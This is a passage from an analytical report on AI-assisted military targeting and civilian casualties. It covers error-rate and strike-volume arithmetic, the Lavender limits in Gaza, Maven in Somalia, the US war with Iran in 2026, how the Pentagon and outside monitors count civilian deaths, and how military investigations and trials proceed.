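People also misidentify targets without a machine's recommendation, so machine-assisted decisions should be compared with those of real officers under pressure. On the USS Vincennes, even a simple program could have displayed "climbing" beside the aircraft while an operator was shouting that it was descending. Software can make such checks without recommending targets.

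An officer and a program could examine each proposed target separately, with either able to block the strike. If each wrongly approves one civilian object in ten, both will approve about one in a hundred, provided they use different evidence and their errors are unrelated. The officer should record a decision before seeing the program's answer, and a third person should examine disagreements, because Holbrook's participants so often deferred to the program.

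Requiring both the officer and the program to approve a target helps protect civilians, but it also delays or prevents attacks on some real targets. If each independently rejects one real target in ten by mistake, both will approve only 81 of every 100 real targets. The other 19 will need more work or escape attack, which gives a commander in a hurry a reason to skip the second check.

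## Speed, volume and the number of civilian deaths allowed

A commander who skips the second check can strike more targets in a day, which adds to civilian deaths even if the error rate stays the same. A force that makes 1,000 strikes and picks the wrong target in 2 percent of them hits 20 wrong targets. If better software halves the error rate to 1 percent but lets the force make 13,000 strikes, the force hits 130 wrong targets. The error rate would have to fall to about 0.15 percent to keep the number at 20.

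Civilians also die at correctly chosen targets, like the watchman's family next door to the missile warehouse. The total therefore has two parts:

civilian deaths = (strikes on wrong targets × average deaths at each) + (strikes on correct targets × average civilian deaths at each)

The table puts invented numbers into this formula, with 10 civilian deaths at every wrong target.

| Campaign | Strikes | Wrong targets | Civilian deaths per correct target | Deaths at wrong targets | Deaths at correct targets | Total |
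|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1,000 | 20 | 0.1 | 200 | 98 | 298 |
| Fast, lower error rate | 13,000 | 130 | 0.1 | 1,300 | 1,287 | 2,587 |
| Fast, looser limit | 13,000 | 130 | 1 | 1,300 | 12,870 | 14,170 |
| Fast, looser limit, no errors | 13,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 13,000 | 13,000 |

The fast campaign kills almost nine times as many civilians as the slow one, even though its error rate is half as high. Raising the limit from one civilian death per ten strikes to one per strike multiplies the fast campaign's total by more than five. At that higher limit, even identifying every target correctly would prevent only 8 percent of the deaths.

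The best argument for speed is that a fast campaign could kill fewer people if it ended the war sooner, since a slow one might need just as many strikes over a longer time.

### Strike counts in Iran

The war with Iran continued after the first campaign, but the official counts cover only the 38 days up to the April ceasefire. They come from two US Central Command fact sheets, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and its sequel on the first 29 days, and from the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026). Defense One reported the figure for the first day.

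| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First day | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 1 to 13 | About 6,000 | 460 |
| Days 14 to 29 | About 5,000 | 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | About 2,000 | 220 |

The pace fell after the first days, although US forces made more than 800 strikes on the last night, according to the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now* (2026). It also reports that 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic and appeared once aircraft were already in the air. Target folders for dynamic targets contain less information, so their error rate is probably higher. If the rate were 2 percent for dynamic targets and 0.5 percent for the other 9,000, dynamic targets would account for 80 of the 125 errors.

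The White House breaks the total down by type, from air defences to naval mines, but its categories cover only about 7,500 targets and leave out about 5,500.

American strikes resumed in June (Sampson, 2026, *US strikes Iranian missile, drone, radar sites*). After one night of strikes in September, Iran's health minister announced 18 dead and 108 wounded. The Iranian Red Crescent said that four of the dead had been at a wedding near the coast (AlaaElDin and Singh, 2026, *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll*). By November the two countries were attacking each other almost daily. US officials told NBC News that the Pentagon had not disclosed most of its recent strikes (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Has Not Disclosed Most US Strikes on Iran*), so nobody outside the government can say how many targets the United States has struck in the whole war.

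The error rate is just as uncertain. If Minab was the only wrong target among the 13,000, as Admiral Cooper's testimony to Congress implied, the error rate was below 0.01 percent, which would be extraordinarily low for any targeting staff. But that figure depends on how hard Central Command looked for other cases. The war correspondent Azmat Khan, interviewed in Responsible Statecraft's *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase ‘precision strikes’ absurd* (2026), accuses the Pentagon of obscuring the truth about civilian deaths. "Precision" can also mean either that a weapon hits what it was aimed at or that the target was correctly chosen. The missiles at Minab hit a building that the planners had aimed at, but it was the wrong target.

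### How staff estimate civilian deaths

*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, a 2012 instruction by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes how the US military estimates collateral damage. Staff first confirm what the target is and draw a circle around it, with a radius that depends on how far the weapon's blast and fragments can do harm. If the circle contains no civilian buildings, the estimate can stop. Otherwise, they look for a smaller bomb, a fuse that detonates the bomb underground or a different angle of attack, and draw the circle again.

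If civilian buildings remain inside the circle, staff estimate casualties. They multiply the affected floor area by the number of people they expect per unit of area, then by the share of those people the weapon is likely to kill or injure.

> A bomb aimed at a command post would damage 1,000 square metres of a neighbouring block of flats. Staff expect the block to hold one person per 100 square metres by day and three by night, and they expect half the people in the damaged part to become casualties. They therefore estimate five casualties by day and 15 by night.

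The physics of the blast is well understood, but the number of people inside is much less certain because it usually comes from tables based on building type and time of day, not from a count. If two families from a bombed district have moved in with each flat's usual residents, the estimate of 15 should be about 45. The American method also leaves out passers-by, since nobody can predict who they will be.

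An approval threshold then determines who may authorise the attack. With a threshold of 10, the local commander could approve the daytime strike in the example, but a more senior officer would have to approve the one at night. The threshold does not cap the number of deaths unless the senior officer sometimes refuses. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed approval from the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. That July, The New York Times reported that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all.

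A strike below the threshold can still fail the legal test of proportionality. Four civilian deaths might be excessive for killing one lookout, even if the threshold is 10.

### The limits in Gaza

In the first weeks of the war in Gaza, the Israeli army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior Hamas operative Lavender marked, according to two of the intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call. The officers said the army had not previously authorised any civilian deaths in assassinations of low-ranking militants. On several occasions, the army approved killing more than 100 civilians to assassinate a battalion or brigade commander.

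The estimates staff compared with these limits were also crude. The officers said the army had largely stopped checking who was in a house before bombing it. Instead, a program took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have fled. If that share was half, it counted a house of ten people as five. But when people flee, some houses are deserted while others fill up with relatives, and a house where an operative is staying is unlikely to be one of the deserted ones.

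The Israel Defense Forces denied using fixed limits of this kind. In their April 2024 statement to The Guardian, they said they assessed the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, not by category, and did not strike when the harm would be excessive.

Later reporting supports the officers' main claim. In December 2024, The New York Times described an order, issued on the afternoon of 7 October 2023, that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes risking the deaths of up to 20 civilians. The Times reported that the limit had rarely reached 10 in earlier wars with Hamas. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack, but said its strikes remained lawful. The two accounts are at least partly compatible, because an officer can assess each target individually and still be allowed to accept 20 deaths. But a limit tied to an operative's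 rank makes it easy for officers to skip the individual judgment that the law requires.

The change in the limit on civilian deaths may have mattered more than Lavender's errors. Suppose the system is wrong about one man in ten and every strike on a house also kills three members of his family. Then 100 strikes kill 300 relatives and 10 wrongly marked men, a total of 310 civilians. A perfect list would spare 40 of them (the 10 men and their 30 relatives) if the army left those ten houses alone, while a rule against bombing junior operatives at home would spare all 310.

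### What share of the dead were civilians

Of the roughly 53,000 people recorded dead in Gaza by May 2025, the Israeli army's database listed about 8,900 as fighters. If everyone else was a civilian, 83 percent of the dead were civilians, which is the share +972 Magazine reported. The New Arab's *Israeli figures reveal that 83% of casualties in Gaza civilians* (2025) reports that the database named 47,653 people as Hamas or Islamic Jihad fighters, so the army believed it had killed about one in five of them.

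The Israeli military disputes the inference and told The Guardian that the figures were incorrect, without specifying which ones. More specific objections concern the data. Besides the fighters whom Israel never identified, the database omits recent recruits and members of smaller groups. The health ministry's total does not separate people killed by Israel from any killed by misfired Palestinian rockets.

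Correcting other errors would raise the share of civilians. The health ministry's count leaves out bodies still under the rubble, and some people the army listed as operatives may have been civilians.

Some of these errors would have to be very large to change the overall picture. Israeli officials have put the number of dead fighters at around 20,000, which would make the civilian share 62 percent. Civilians would be half the dead only if the army had killed about 26,500 fighters, three times as many as its intelligence staff had listed. Arab News' *Gaza civilian death toll could be as high as 83%* (2025) quotes a retired Israeli general who saw "absolutely no connection" between the announced numbers and reality.

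The 83 percent figure is not an error rate for Lavender or any other system. An army that identified every fighter correctly would still produce that share if it killed five civilians for every fighter. The figure also covers all deaths in the war, including those from shelling, ground fighting and strikes on buildings, and the public cannot tell which of them began with a software recommendation.

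### Somalia before and after Maven

In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) tried to compare civilian harm in Somalia before and after the Maven targeting system arrived at the Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The investigation used Airwars' records of alleged American strikes.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
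| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 came from the larger number of strikes and 19 from the higher rate. A larger share of strikes harmed civilians, but those that did were not much deadlier than before, at between two and three deaths each.

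With numbers this small, the higher rate could be chance. A harm rate of one in seven is about nine of the first 64 strikes, and one in five is about 31 of the next 153. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap that size would still appear by chance in roughly one comparison out of four. A single strike can also dominate such an average. The Pentagon has accepted that two American strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). That is more than the minimum toll of all 217 strikes in the Somali comparison.

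The rules for strikes also changed in 2017, some months before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened both conditions and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. It also used private contractors more. Looser rules would probably raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without AI.

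Shabibi notes that more strikes would also be expected if Maven had worked as intended, finding targets and speeding up attacks. But the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes the software assisted. Some may not have involved it, particularly early on, because analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the first version. The investigation concludes that the role of AI in civilian harm is "nigh impossible" to establish from a large enough sample.

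Counts of the dead also vary widely. Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) cites the research institute New America, which attributes only 6 to 31 civilian deaths to the 219 American strikes of Trump's first term. Airwars' own summary page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a minimum of 91 for all the years since 2007, while the comparison gives at least 104 for only four of those years. The summary counts only deaths from declared or likely American strikes whose reporting Airwars rated as fair or better, so the comparison presumably includes weaker reports. Including them does not invalidate the comparison if Airwars applied the same standard before and after December 2017.

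The Somali figures therefore do not show that Maven killed more civilians. They do count against the claim that it made strikes there safer, since any such benefit was too small to offset the looser rules. Data from later years may never settle the question, because US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports this change and counts at least 104 US strikes in the first eleven months of 2026.

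### The case that AI can reduce harm

Larry Lewis makes the most careful argument that AI can protect civilians. He studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the US military and later worked at CNA, a nonprofit research organisation that advises the Navy. Lewis examined the causes of past incidents and asked which of them software could prevent. Crews often mistook civilians for fighters or did not know that civilians were near a real target.

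In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Lewis and his CNA colleague Andrew Ilachinski proposed software to help prevent such failures. One program would monitor the video in the last minutes before a strike and warn the crew if a person walked into the blast area. Another would compare the scene with the one used for the collateral damage estimate and report any change. A third would detect when a crew had lost the vehicle it was following and started following a similar one. Image recognition could also check for protected symbols, such as a red cross on a roof.

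Current software can easily do all of this. A program can watch a whole picture at once, while a tired crew watches the target. A computer can check a target's coordinates against the no-strike list in a fraction of a second, and it could search maps and business listings for schools and clinics missing from the list, such as the school in Minab.

False alarms also do much less harm in detecting civilians than in finding targets. If a detector mistakes a goat for a child, the crew loses a minute or the chance to strike, whereas mistaking a drainpipe for a launcher may kill people. A military could therefore set the detection threshold for civilians very low, accepting many false alarms in order to miss few people, though crews would start to ignore the warnings if almost all of them were false.

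Supporters also expect software to free time for review. Suppose a staff with 600 working hours a day spends five hours preparing each target and one hour checking it. It can process 100 targets a day. Software then cuts preparation to one hour. The staff could keep to 100 targets and check each for five hours, or keep the one-hour check and prepare 300. At the same error rate, the second choice triples the number of wrong targets.

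The public record suggests that armed forces tend to use any time AI saves to produce more targets. Israeli officers described pressure to produce targets and less time spent checking them, and American officials have praised Maven mainly for its speed. The Pentagon also cut its civilian-protection staff, leaving fewer people to use any time saved. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. An assistant could help a full team examine more cases, but it is a poor substitute for the team because someone still has to question witnesses and argue with a commander.

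Palantir now presents its products as a way to protect civilians. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links this change to the company's difficulties in a divided Washington. A spokesperson told Shabibi that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The functions that the company added after Minab to look for outdated intelligence fit this description better than those that speed up strikes. But neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published figures showing that strikes planned with Maven kill fewer civilians.

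Drone strikes show why such figures matter. The Guardian reported in 2013 that Lewis, using classified data on Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011, had found drone strikes about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. Drones can watch a target for hours, and American officials often described their strikes as unusually accurate, but jet pilots had received better training in avoiding civilian casualties. Without the comparison, nobody would have known to improve drone crews' training.

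### What a fair comparison would need

A similar study of AI would need a record, for every strike, of which software the staff used and for what. It should measure the effects of programs that propose targets separately from those of programs that check targets against the no-strike list. It would also have to compare strikes made under the same rules and against similar targets, because attacking a missile battery in a desert poses a very different risk to civilians from attacking a man in a block of flats. The best way to arrange this would be to give the software to randomly chosen units a few months before the others.

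Investigators would then have to search equally hard for civilian deaths in both groups, without knowing which strikes had used the software. They would need to report total deaths as well as deaths per strike, since a system that halves deaths per strike but triples the number of strikes raises total deaths by 50%. They should also record whether the attacks achieved their military purpose. Otherwise a unit could appear safer only because it had attacked fewer militarily important targets.

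By the usual statistical standards, the study would need about 900 strikes with the software and 900 without it to detect a fall from 20 to 15 percent in the share of strikes that harm civilians. There were 217 strikes in Somalia over four years, but the campaign in Iran passed 1,800 within days. The military's systems should hold much of the information on how staff chose the targets in Iran, but the Pentagon has not released it.

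## How armed forces count the civilians they kill

Such a study would need a count of the civilians each strike killed, as well as a record of how staff chose each target. The United States has an elaborate procedure for counting civilian deaths, but journalists have checked enough of the results on the ground to show that they are often far too low.

### From allegation to finding

A civilian harm assessment begins when someone reports that a strike may have hurt civilians. The report can come from a pilot or analyst who spots a child in the video, or from a relative, journalist or monitoring group. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed 191 incidents of civilian harm that the military had accepted in the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Military sources had helped to identify all but 23 of them, yet outside reports accounted for 58 percent of the casualties, according to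 *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a review that Congress required and the RAND Corporation led. The military usually notices people hit in the open or in a car, but often misses those under a collapsed roof.

Suppose a man writes to Central Command that a bomb killed six of his relatives at home on the evening of 3 May. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 describes the steps that would follow.

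The message goes to a civilian harm assessment cell, a small team at the regional command. The cell needs a date, a time, a specific place and some reason to think American forces were responsible, and it should ask the man for anything missing. It then searches the records of strikes around that place and time. If it finds no strikes, it can recommend closing the case.

If a strike matches, the cell or another unit collects the planning documents, drone video, intelligence reports, news stories and social media posts, and it may interview witnesses. Nobody directly involved in the strike may help assess it. The assessors then decide whether the strike "more likely than not" hurt civilians. Defense officials told the RAND team that this means a probability of 51 percent. A commander or the commander's delegate approves the finding, sends it back or orders a fuller investigation.

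Even if the commander accepts that the bomb killed all six, the man has no right to compensation, because the American law on foreigners' claims against US forces excludes claims arising from combat. A commander may offer an ex gratia payment to express sympathy without admitting fault. Under interim rules from 2020, only civilians "friendly to the United States" can receive these payments, and commanders should consider whether the money would serve the mission.

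McNerney and colleagues found that payments in Afghanistan between 2015 and 2019 ranged from $131 to $40,000. Six payments in Iraq in 2019 averaged $4,000, and the RAND team knew of only one in Syria. An official said the campaign against Islamic State led to few payments because few American troops were on the ground.

### Counting from outside

Airwars staff look for reports from local people in local-language news and social media every day and record every allegation of civilian harm, according to Airwars' *Casualty Recording*. Specialists then compare the sources, locate the strike if they can, and put each entry through at least three rounds of review.

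Airwars grades each incident. It is "confirmed" if an armed force has accepted responsibility, "fair" if two or more credible sources report it and the force probably acted nearby that day, "weak" if only one source reports it, and "contested" if sources blame different forces.

This method has weaknesses that the military's does not. Airwars cannot see strike logs or drone video, so it may blame the wrong air force when several are bombing the same city. It can miss a death that nobody posts about, and it may count a fighter as a civilian if his family and neighbours describe him as one. In Gaza, where sources rarely name Israel, Airwars grades an incident "fair" if just one source names a force. That is reasonable where one air force does nearly all the bombing, but it raises the risk of blaming Israel for a misfired Palestinian rocket.

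The two methods can produce very different totals. For 2019, the Pentagon counted 21 civilians killed in Syria, while Airwars counted between 490 and 1,118. In Afghanistan that year, the Pentagon counted 108 and the United Nations 559. Michael McNerney, who led the RAND review, called Airwars' procedures "very rigorous" and the military's "flawed by comparison" (Tritten, 2022, *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes*).

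Combining the military's records with those of outside monitors would be better than using either alone, since the military knows where its bombs fell and the monitors know who died there. The US-led coalition against Islamic State asked Airwars for details such as coordinates, but documents released later showed that in many cases this help achieved nothing (Responsible Statecraft, *In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths*, 2022).

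### The New York Times files

The most thorough check of the official counts began in March 2017, when the journalist Azmat Khan started requesting the assessments under the Freedom of Information Act. She obtained more than 5,400 pages, but only through lawsuits that lawyers from the Reporters Committee (2022), a press-freedom group, helped to bring.

*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation, analysed 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had accepted the allegations in 216 of these, about one in six. The Times visited the sites of 60 accepted cases and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. In 35 of the accepted cases, it found the exact point of impact and people who had been there, then checked the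 casualties against death certificates, identity papers and hospital records.

In one rejected case, a strike on 6 January 2017 targeted a house in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul that the military believed only foreign fighters used. Assessors dismissed the allegation after watching 82 seconds of video recorded after the strike, which showed no dead civilians. The strike killed 16 civilians, including three children and the mother-in-law of Rafi Al Iraqi. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after the Times had pursued the case for years.

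Other cases ended at the first search for a matching strike. After reading that a strike had hit a funeral in western Mosul, an officer looked for strikes near the closest cemetery, found none and closed the case. The mourners had gathered at the dead man's home, as is customary, and the strike killed 11 of them.

The causes of death Khan found on the ground differed from those in the files. The categories in the table overlap, and casualties include the injured.

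| Cause | In the Pentagon's accepted cases | At the sites the Times visited |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians mistaken for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of cases, nearly a third of casualties |
| Civilians present but not noticed | A fifth of cases | 37% of cases, nearly three quarters of casualties |
| Explosives at the target blew up | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |
| Someone entered the area after firing | More than half of cases, 10% of casualties | Not given |

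The last row probably reflects how the military looked for harm. Assessors look for it on video, which shows a man who walks into the picture seconds before impact but not a family indoors, either before the strike or after it. Accidents like the first therefore look the most common in the files because they are the most visible.

The official tolls were too low even in many cases the military had accepted. When the allegation came from journalists or aid groups who had already investigated on the ground, the military's figure was about right. In the other cases, the Times found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had. The widest gap was at Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet bombed in July 2016. American forces reported killing 85 fighters and, after an investigation, conceded that up to 24 civilians might have died among them. Khan documented the deaths of more than 120 villagers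 and found no evidence of fighters near the four houses where they had been sheltering.

No file recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action, and only one mentioned a "possible violation" of the rules of engagement. The military recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 percent of accepted cases. Only a quarter of the files included any further review, recommendations or lessons. Investigators visited one site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. Because investigators collected so little evidence, the lack of wrongdoing findings does not show that the strikes were lawful.

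A Central Command spokesman told the Times that investigators may be unable to reach a site in hostile territory. That was true of Raqqa while Islamic State held it. This explanation is weaker for Mosul, which Iraqi forces had retaken by July 2017 and where reporters could work.

The Times sample is also limited, because Khan had fewer than half of the assessments and reporters could examine only the sites they could find and reach. The percentages in the right-hand column are therefore rough, but these limits would not explain the difference between a count of 120 dead villagers and a count of 24.

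### Why the military misses deaths

The RAND team had official access and reached similar conclusions. It interviewed more than 80 people and drew a random sample from over 3,000 assessments and related documents. It attributed much of the undercount to assessors relying too heavily on aerial video. In one study of operations in Afghanistan in 2010, aerial video missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases that ground investigations later uncovered.

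With a failure rate that high, a video without bodies should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose the other evidence puts the chance that a strike on a house killed civilians at 60 percent, and then the video shows no bodies. If video misses 19 in 21 such cases, and never shows bodies when nobody died, the chance falls only to about 58 percent:

(0.6 × 19/21) ÷ (0.6 × 19/21 + 0.4) ≈ 0.58

That is still "more likely than not", so the military should accept the allegation. McNerney and colleagues found that when strikes hit buildings, it often treated the absence of bodies as a reason to reject the allegation. Assessors wanted proof from the military's own records. In March 2017, for example, American forces bombed a school near Raqqa that they believed held 30 Islamic State fighters. The military dismissed reports of civilian deaths because it had no picture of any. It reversed its finding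 after Human Rights Watch interviewed local people, who said that families had been living in the school.

The strike records were unreliable. Staff typed some of them by hand, and one official had to fly to another country to fetch a copy of a video database that the military had replaced. Officers checked allegations against these records, and Khan found that more than half of the rejected allegations failed because officers could not match them to a logged strike or found too many possible matches. The officers doing the matching were often junior and had no training for it. An official at Africa Command called the work an "assignment that no one wants to handle".

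Some of this could have come to light earlier. Larry Lewis, the civilian-casualty researcher who also worked on the RAND review, analysed the assessments as a group for the Joint Chiefs' 2018 study, but the published version left out almost all of his findings. In December 2023, the Pentagon issued an instruction that standardised assessments across its commands. Little more than a year later, Hegseth began cutting civilian-protection staff.

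### Mosul in 2017 and Yemen in 2025

Armed forces can count civilian deaths well when they send investigators to the site. On 17 March 2017, a coalition aircraft attacked two Islamic State snipers on a building in the al-Jadida district of Mosul. The planners did not know that civilians were sheltering below or that there were explosives at the site. Investigators inspected the ruins twice and found that 101 people had died in the bottom of the building. Airwars reports that the United States, under pressure, eventually accepted 105 deaths from the strike.

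No American admission came close to that one until August 2026, when the Pentagon's report on the previous year reached the press. The report accepts that three strikes killed 153 civilians during the campaign against Yemen's Houthi movement in the spring of 2025. The Pentagon had counted two civilian deaths for all of 2024, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

The first strike killed five people in Sanaa on 6 April. The second, on 17 April, killed 80 at the port of Ras Isa, most of them port workers. The third, on 28 April, hit a migrant detention centre in Saada. The report's table lists 68 dead and 47 injured there, while its text reverses the numbers. The table must be right, because only 68 deaths bring the total to 153.

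For the three strikes the military assessed, its figures were close to those of Airwars, which had referred the cases to it. Airwars had counted three or four dead in Sanaa, fewer than the Pentagon, and at least 84 at Ras Isa. The two disagree about the rest of the campaign. Airwars documented at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents in total. The Pentagon's count equals 68 percent of those deaths but covers only 10 percent of the incidents.

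Other outside counts are similar. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Yemen Data Project recorded at least 238 deaths. Mwatana for Human Rights, the Yemeni group that published *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026), attributed 208 deaths to Trump's second term, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The counts may share some sources, so their agreement does not fully confirm them.

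In February 2026, Central Command was still assessing 15 more incidents in Yemen, and Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that three in Somalia were also open. Even if the command accepts all 15, the official count will still leave out at least 12 of the incidents on Airwars' list.

The assessors interviewed no witnesses and visited none of the three sites, which the Department of War attributes to the "contested nature" of the area. The department judged payments to relatives "not appropriate" in all three cases, without explaining why. In the same report, it made two corrections about eight years after the deaths concerned. It acknowledged eight deaths from a ground raid in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, in January 2018, based on interviews and site visits. It also added a teenage boy to the two people whom the military had already admitted killing near El Burr, Somalia, in April 2018.

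The official total also depends on who the government counts as a civilian. American forces killed more than 120 people in attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific in 2025, Turse writes. The administration calls them "narcoterrorists" but has produced no evidence, and the report finds no civilian casualties in that campaign. Even a complete count of the dead would not correct this kind of undercount, because the dispute is over whether they were civilians.

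### What Britain, the Netherlands and Israel publish

The American report has gaps, but Airwars calls the United States one of the only countries whose military publicly reports the civilians it has killed. Congress had to pass a law requiring the report.

Britain claimed that its air force had killed or injured 4,617 enemy fighters in Iraq and Syria and killed one civilian, according to The Conversation. It also said it could not visit the sites of its strikes. The American military, which also watched the war mostly from the air, acknowledged 1,417 civilian deaths. Britain flew far fewer missions, but its count of one is hard to believe because it did not inspect the sites. Outside monitors counted at least 7,500 civilian deaths, but that figure appears to cover the whole coalition, so we cannot use it to estimate Britain's share.

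The coalition makes such estimates difficult because, as a matter of policy, it attributes every civilian death to "Coalition" action and does not name the country that dropped the bomb. The Netherlands benefited from this policy after Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015. The Dutch would carry out only strikes with an expected civilian toll of zero, and American planners had reworked the plan until their model produced that number. But displaced families were living among the factories, and as many as 70 people died when the explosives in the bombed factory blew up. Khan reports that the Dutch defence minister worked to suppress the findings of the military's investigation.

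Israel announces how many fighters it believes it has killed in Gaza, but it publishes no strike-by-strike list of civilian deaths. Outsiders can therefore estimate the civilian share of deaths only for the war as a whole. They cannot trace deaths to particular strikes or to the systems that proposed those strikes.

### Measuring AI with an unreliable count

The share of harmful strikes that investigators recognise depends on how many investigators there are and how hard they look. If they recognised one in ten every year, a fall in the official number would still mean that fewer strikes had harmed civilians. Because the share varies, comparing official numbers from different periods can mislead. The table shows how, using an invented force that makes 1,000 strikes before it adopts targeting software and 1,000 after.

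| Situation | Strikes that harmed civilians | Share recognised | Official count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Software helps, more investigators | 15 | 40% | 6 |
| Software does damage, fewer investigators | 60 | 5% | 3 |

In the second row, the software halves the number of harmful strikes, but the official count doubles. In the third row, harmful strikes double while the count stays the same. The United States faces a real risk of something like the third row, because Central Command lost nearly all of its civilian-harm team while use of Maven was spreading.

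Assessments are also worst at finding the error that matters most for targeting software, mistaking a civilian for a fighter, because on video a wrongly targeted man who dies alone in his car looks like any dead fighter. Missing these errors also hides the benefits of good software. A program that identified everyone correctly would have affected only 4 percent of the accepted cases, judging by the Pentagon's files, but 17 percent, with nearly a third of the casualties, judging by Khan's visits.

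Even a complete count of civilian deaths would not show how often the military hits the wrong target, because civilians also die at targets it meant to hit. After the strike on the port of Ras Isa, Central Command said that it had acted to eliminate a source of fuel for the Houthis, according to the Associated Press (2026). Nothing public suggests that a person or a program mistook the port for something else. Under the Pentagon's rules, one purpose of an assessment is to identify the causes of harm, but its report doesn't give the cause of the harm from any of the three strikes in Yemen.

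A better method is to start from a list of strikes and visit every site on it, whether or not anyone has complained. Khan and a sociologist did this for 103 strikes in one part of northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed a civilian. GIJN's *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War* reports that this was 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed, which implies an official rate of about one strike in 155. If the 103 strikes were typical of the area, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 28 percent after allowing for sampling error, and even 12 percent is many times the official rate.

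No armed force has published a comparison of civilian deaths from strikes with and without targeting software. A survey of the strike sites could supply the death counts if surveyors arrived while neighbours could still say who had lived there.

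## Military investigations, discipline and trials

A survey of strike sites can show how many civilians died, but investigators, commanders and prosecutors decide whether to punish anyone. They usually belong to the same armed force as the people they are judging, and most cases end long before trial.

### From an incident to a court-martial

Suppose an American soldier shoots an unarmed farmer, and another member of the patrol tells their commander. Pentagon policy requires the commander to report a possible war crime to higher headquarters. The commander also conducts a preliminary inquiry, which may consist of only a few interviews. If the rest of the patrol agree that the farmer was reaching for a gun, the case may go no further.

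After a larger incident, such as an air strike that kills dozens of people, a senior officer usually appoints another officer, rarely a detective, to run an administrative investigation. People can lose their posts as a result, but the investigation cannot send them to prison. If the evidence suggests a crime, the case should go to military detectives, who take sworn statements and examine weapons and phones.

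Someone must then decide whether to hold a court-martial, which is a military criminal trial. A commander can instead choose a reprimand or nonjudicial punishment, such as extra duty or demotion. Neither gives the soldier a criminal conviction.

| Stage | Who has discretion | How a case can end there |
|---|---|---|
| Command inquiry | The unit's commander or a more senior one | No report, or a finding that the killing was lawful |
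| Criminal investigation | Military detectives | Too little evidence of a crime |
| Decision to charge | A special prosecutor for murder and manslaughter, a commander for most other military offences | No action, a reprimand or nonjudicial punishment |
| Trial | A military judge, often with a panel of service members | Acquittal, or a plea to a lesser offence |
| Clemency | Appeal courts, parole boards, senior officials and the president | A shorter sentence or a pardon |

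Commanders used to decide whether to bring murder charges. Congress gave that decision to special prosecutors outside the accused's chain of command for offences committed from 28 December 2023, mainly because of how commanders had handled sexual assault. Dereliction of duty, which means failing to do one's job with proper care, is the most likely charge after a mistaken strike, and commanders can still decide how to handle it.

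The president can pardon a soldier even before trial. In November 2019, Trump pardoned Mathew Golsteyn, an Army major awaiting trial on a charge of murdering an Afghan he suspected of making bombs, so no court will rule on that charge. Trump also pardoned Clint Lorance, a lieutenant who had served six years of a 19-year murder sentence for ordering his men to fire on three Afghans on a motorcycle. Several of Lorance's soldiers had testified against him. A year later, Trump pardoned four guards from the security company Blackwater, whom a civilian court had convicted over the shooting of Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square.

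### The In the Dark database

Until 2024, nobody outside the military could say how many cases get through these stages. That year, the team behind The New Yorker's podcast In the Dark published a database of possible American war crimes in Iraq and Afghanistan. *The War Crimes That the Military Buried* (Pulitzer Center, 2024) describes the team's work.

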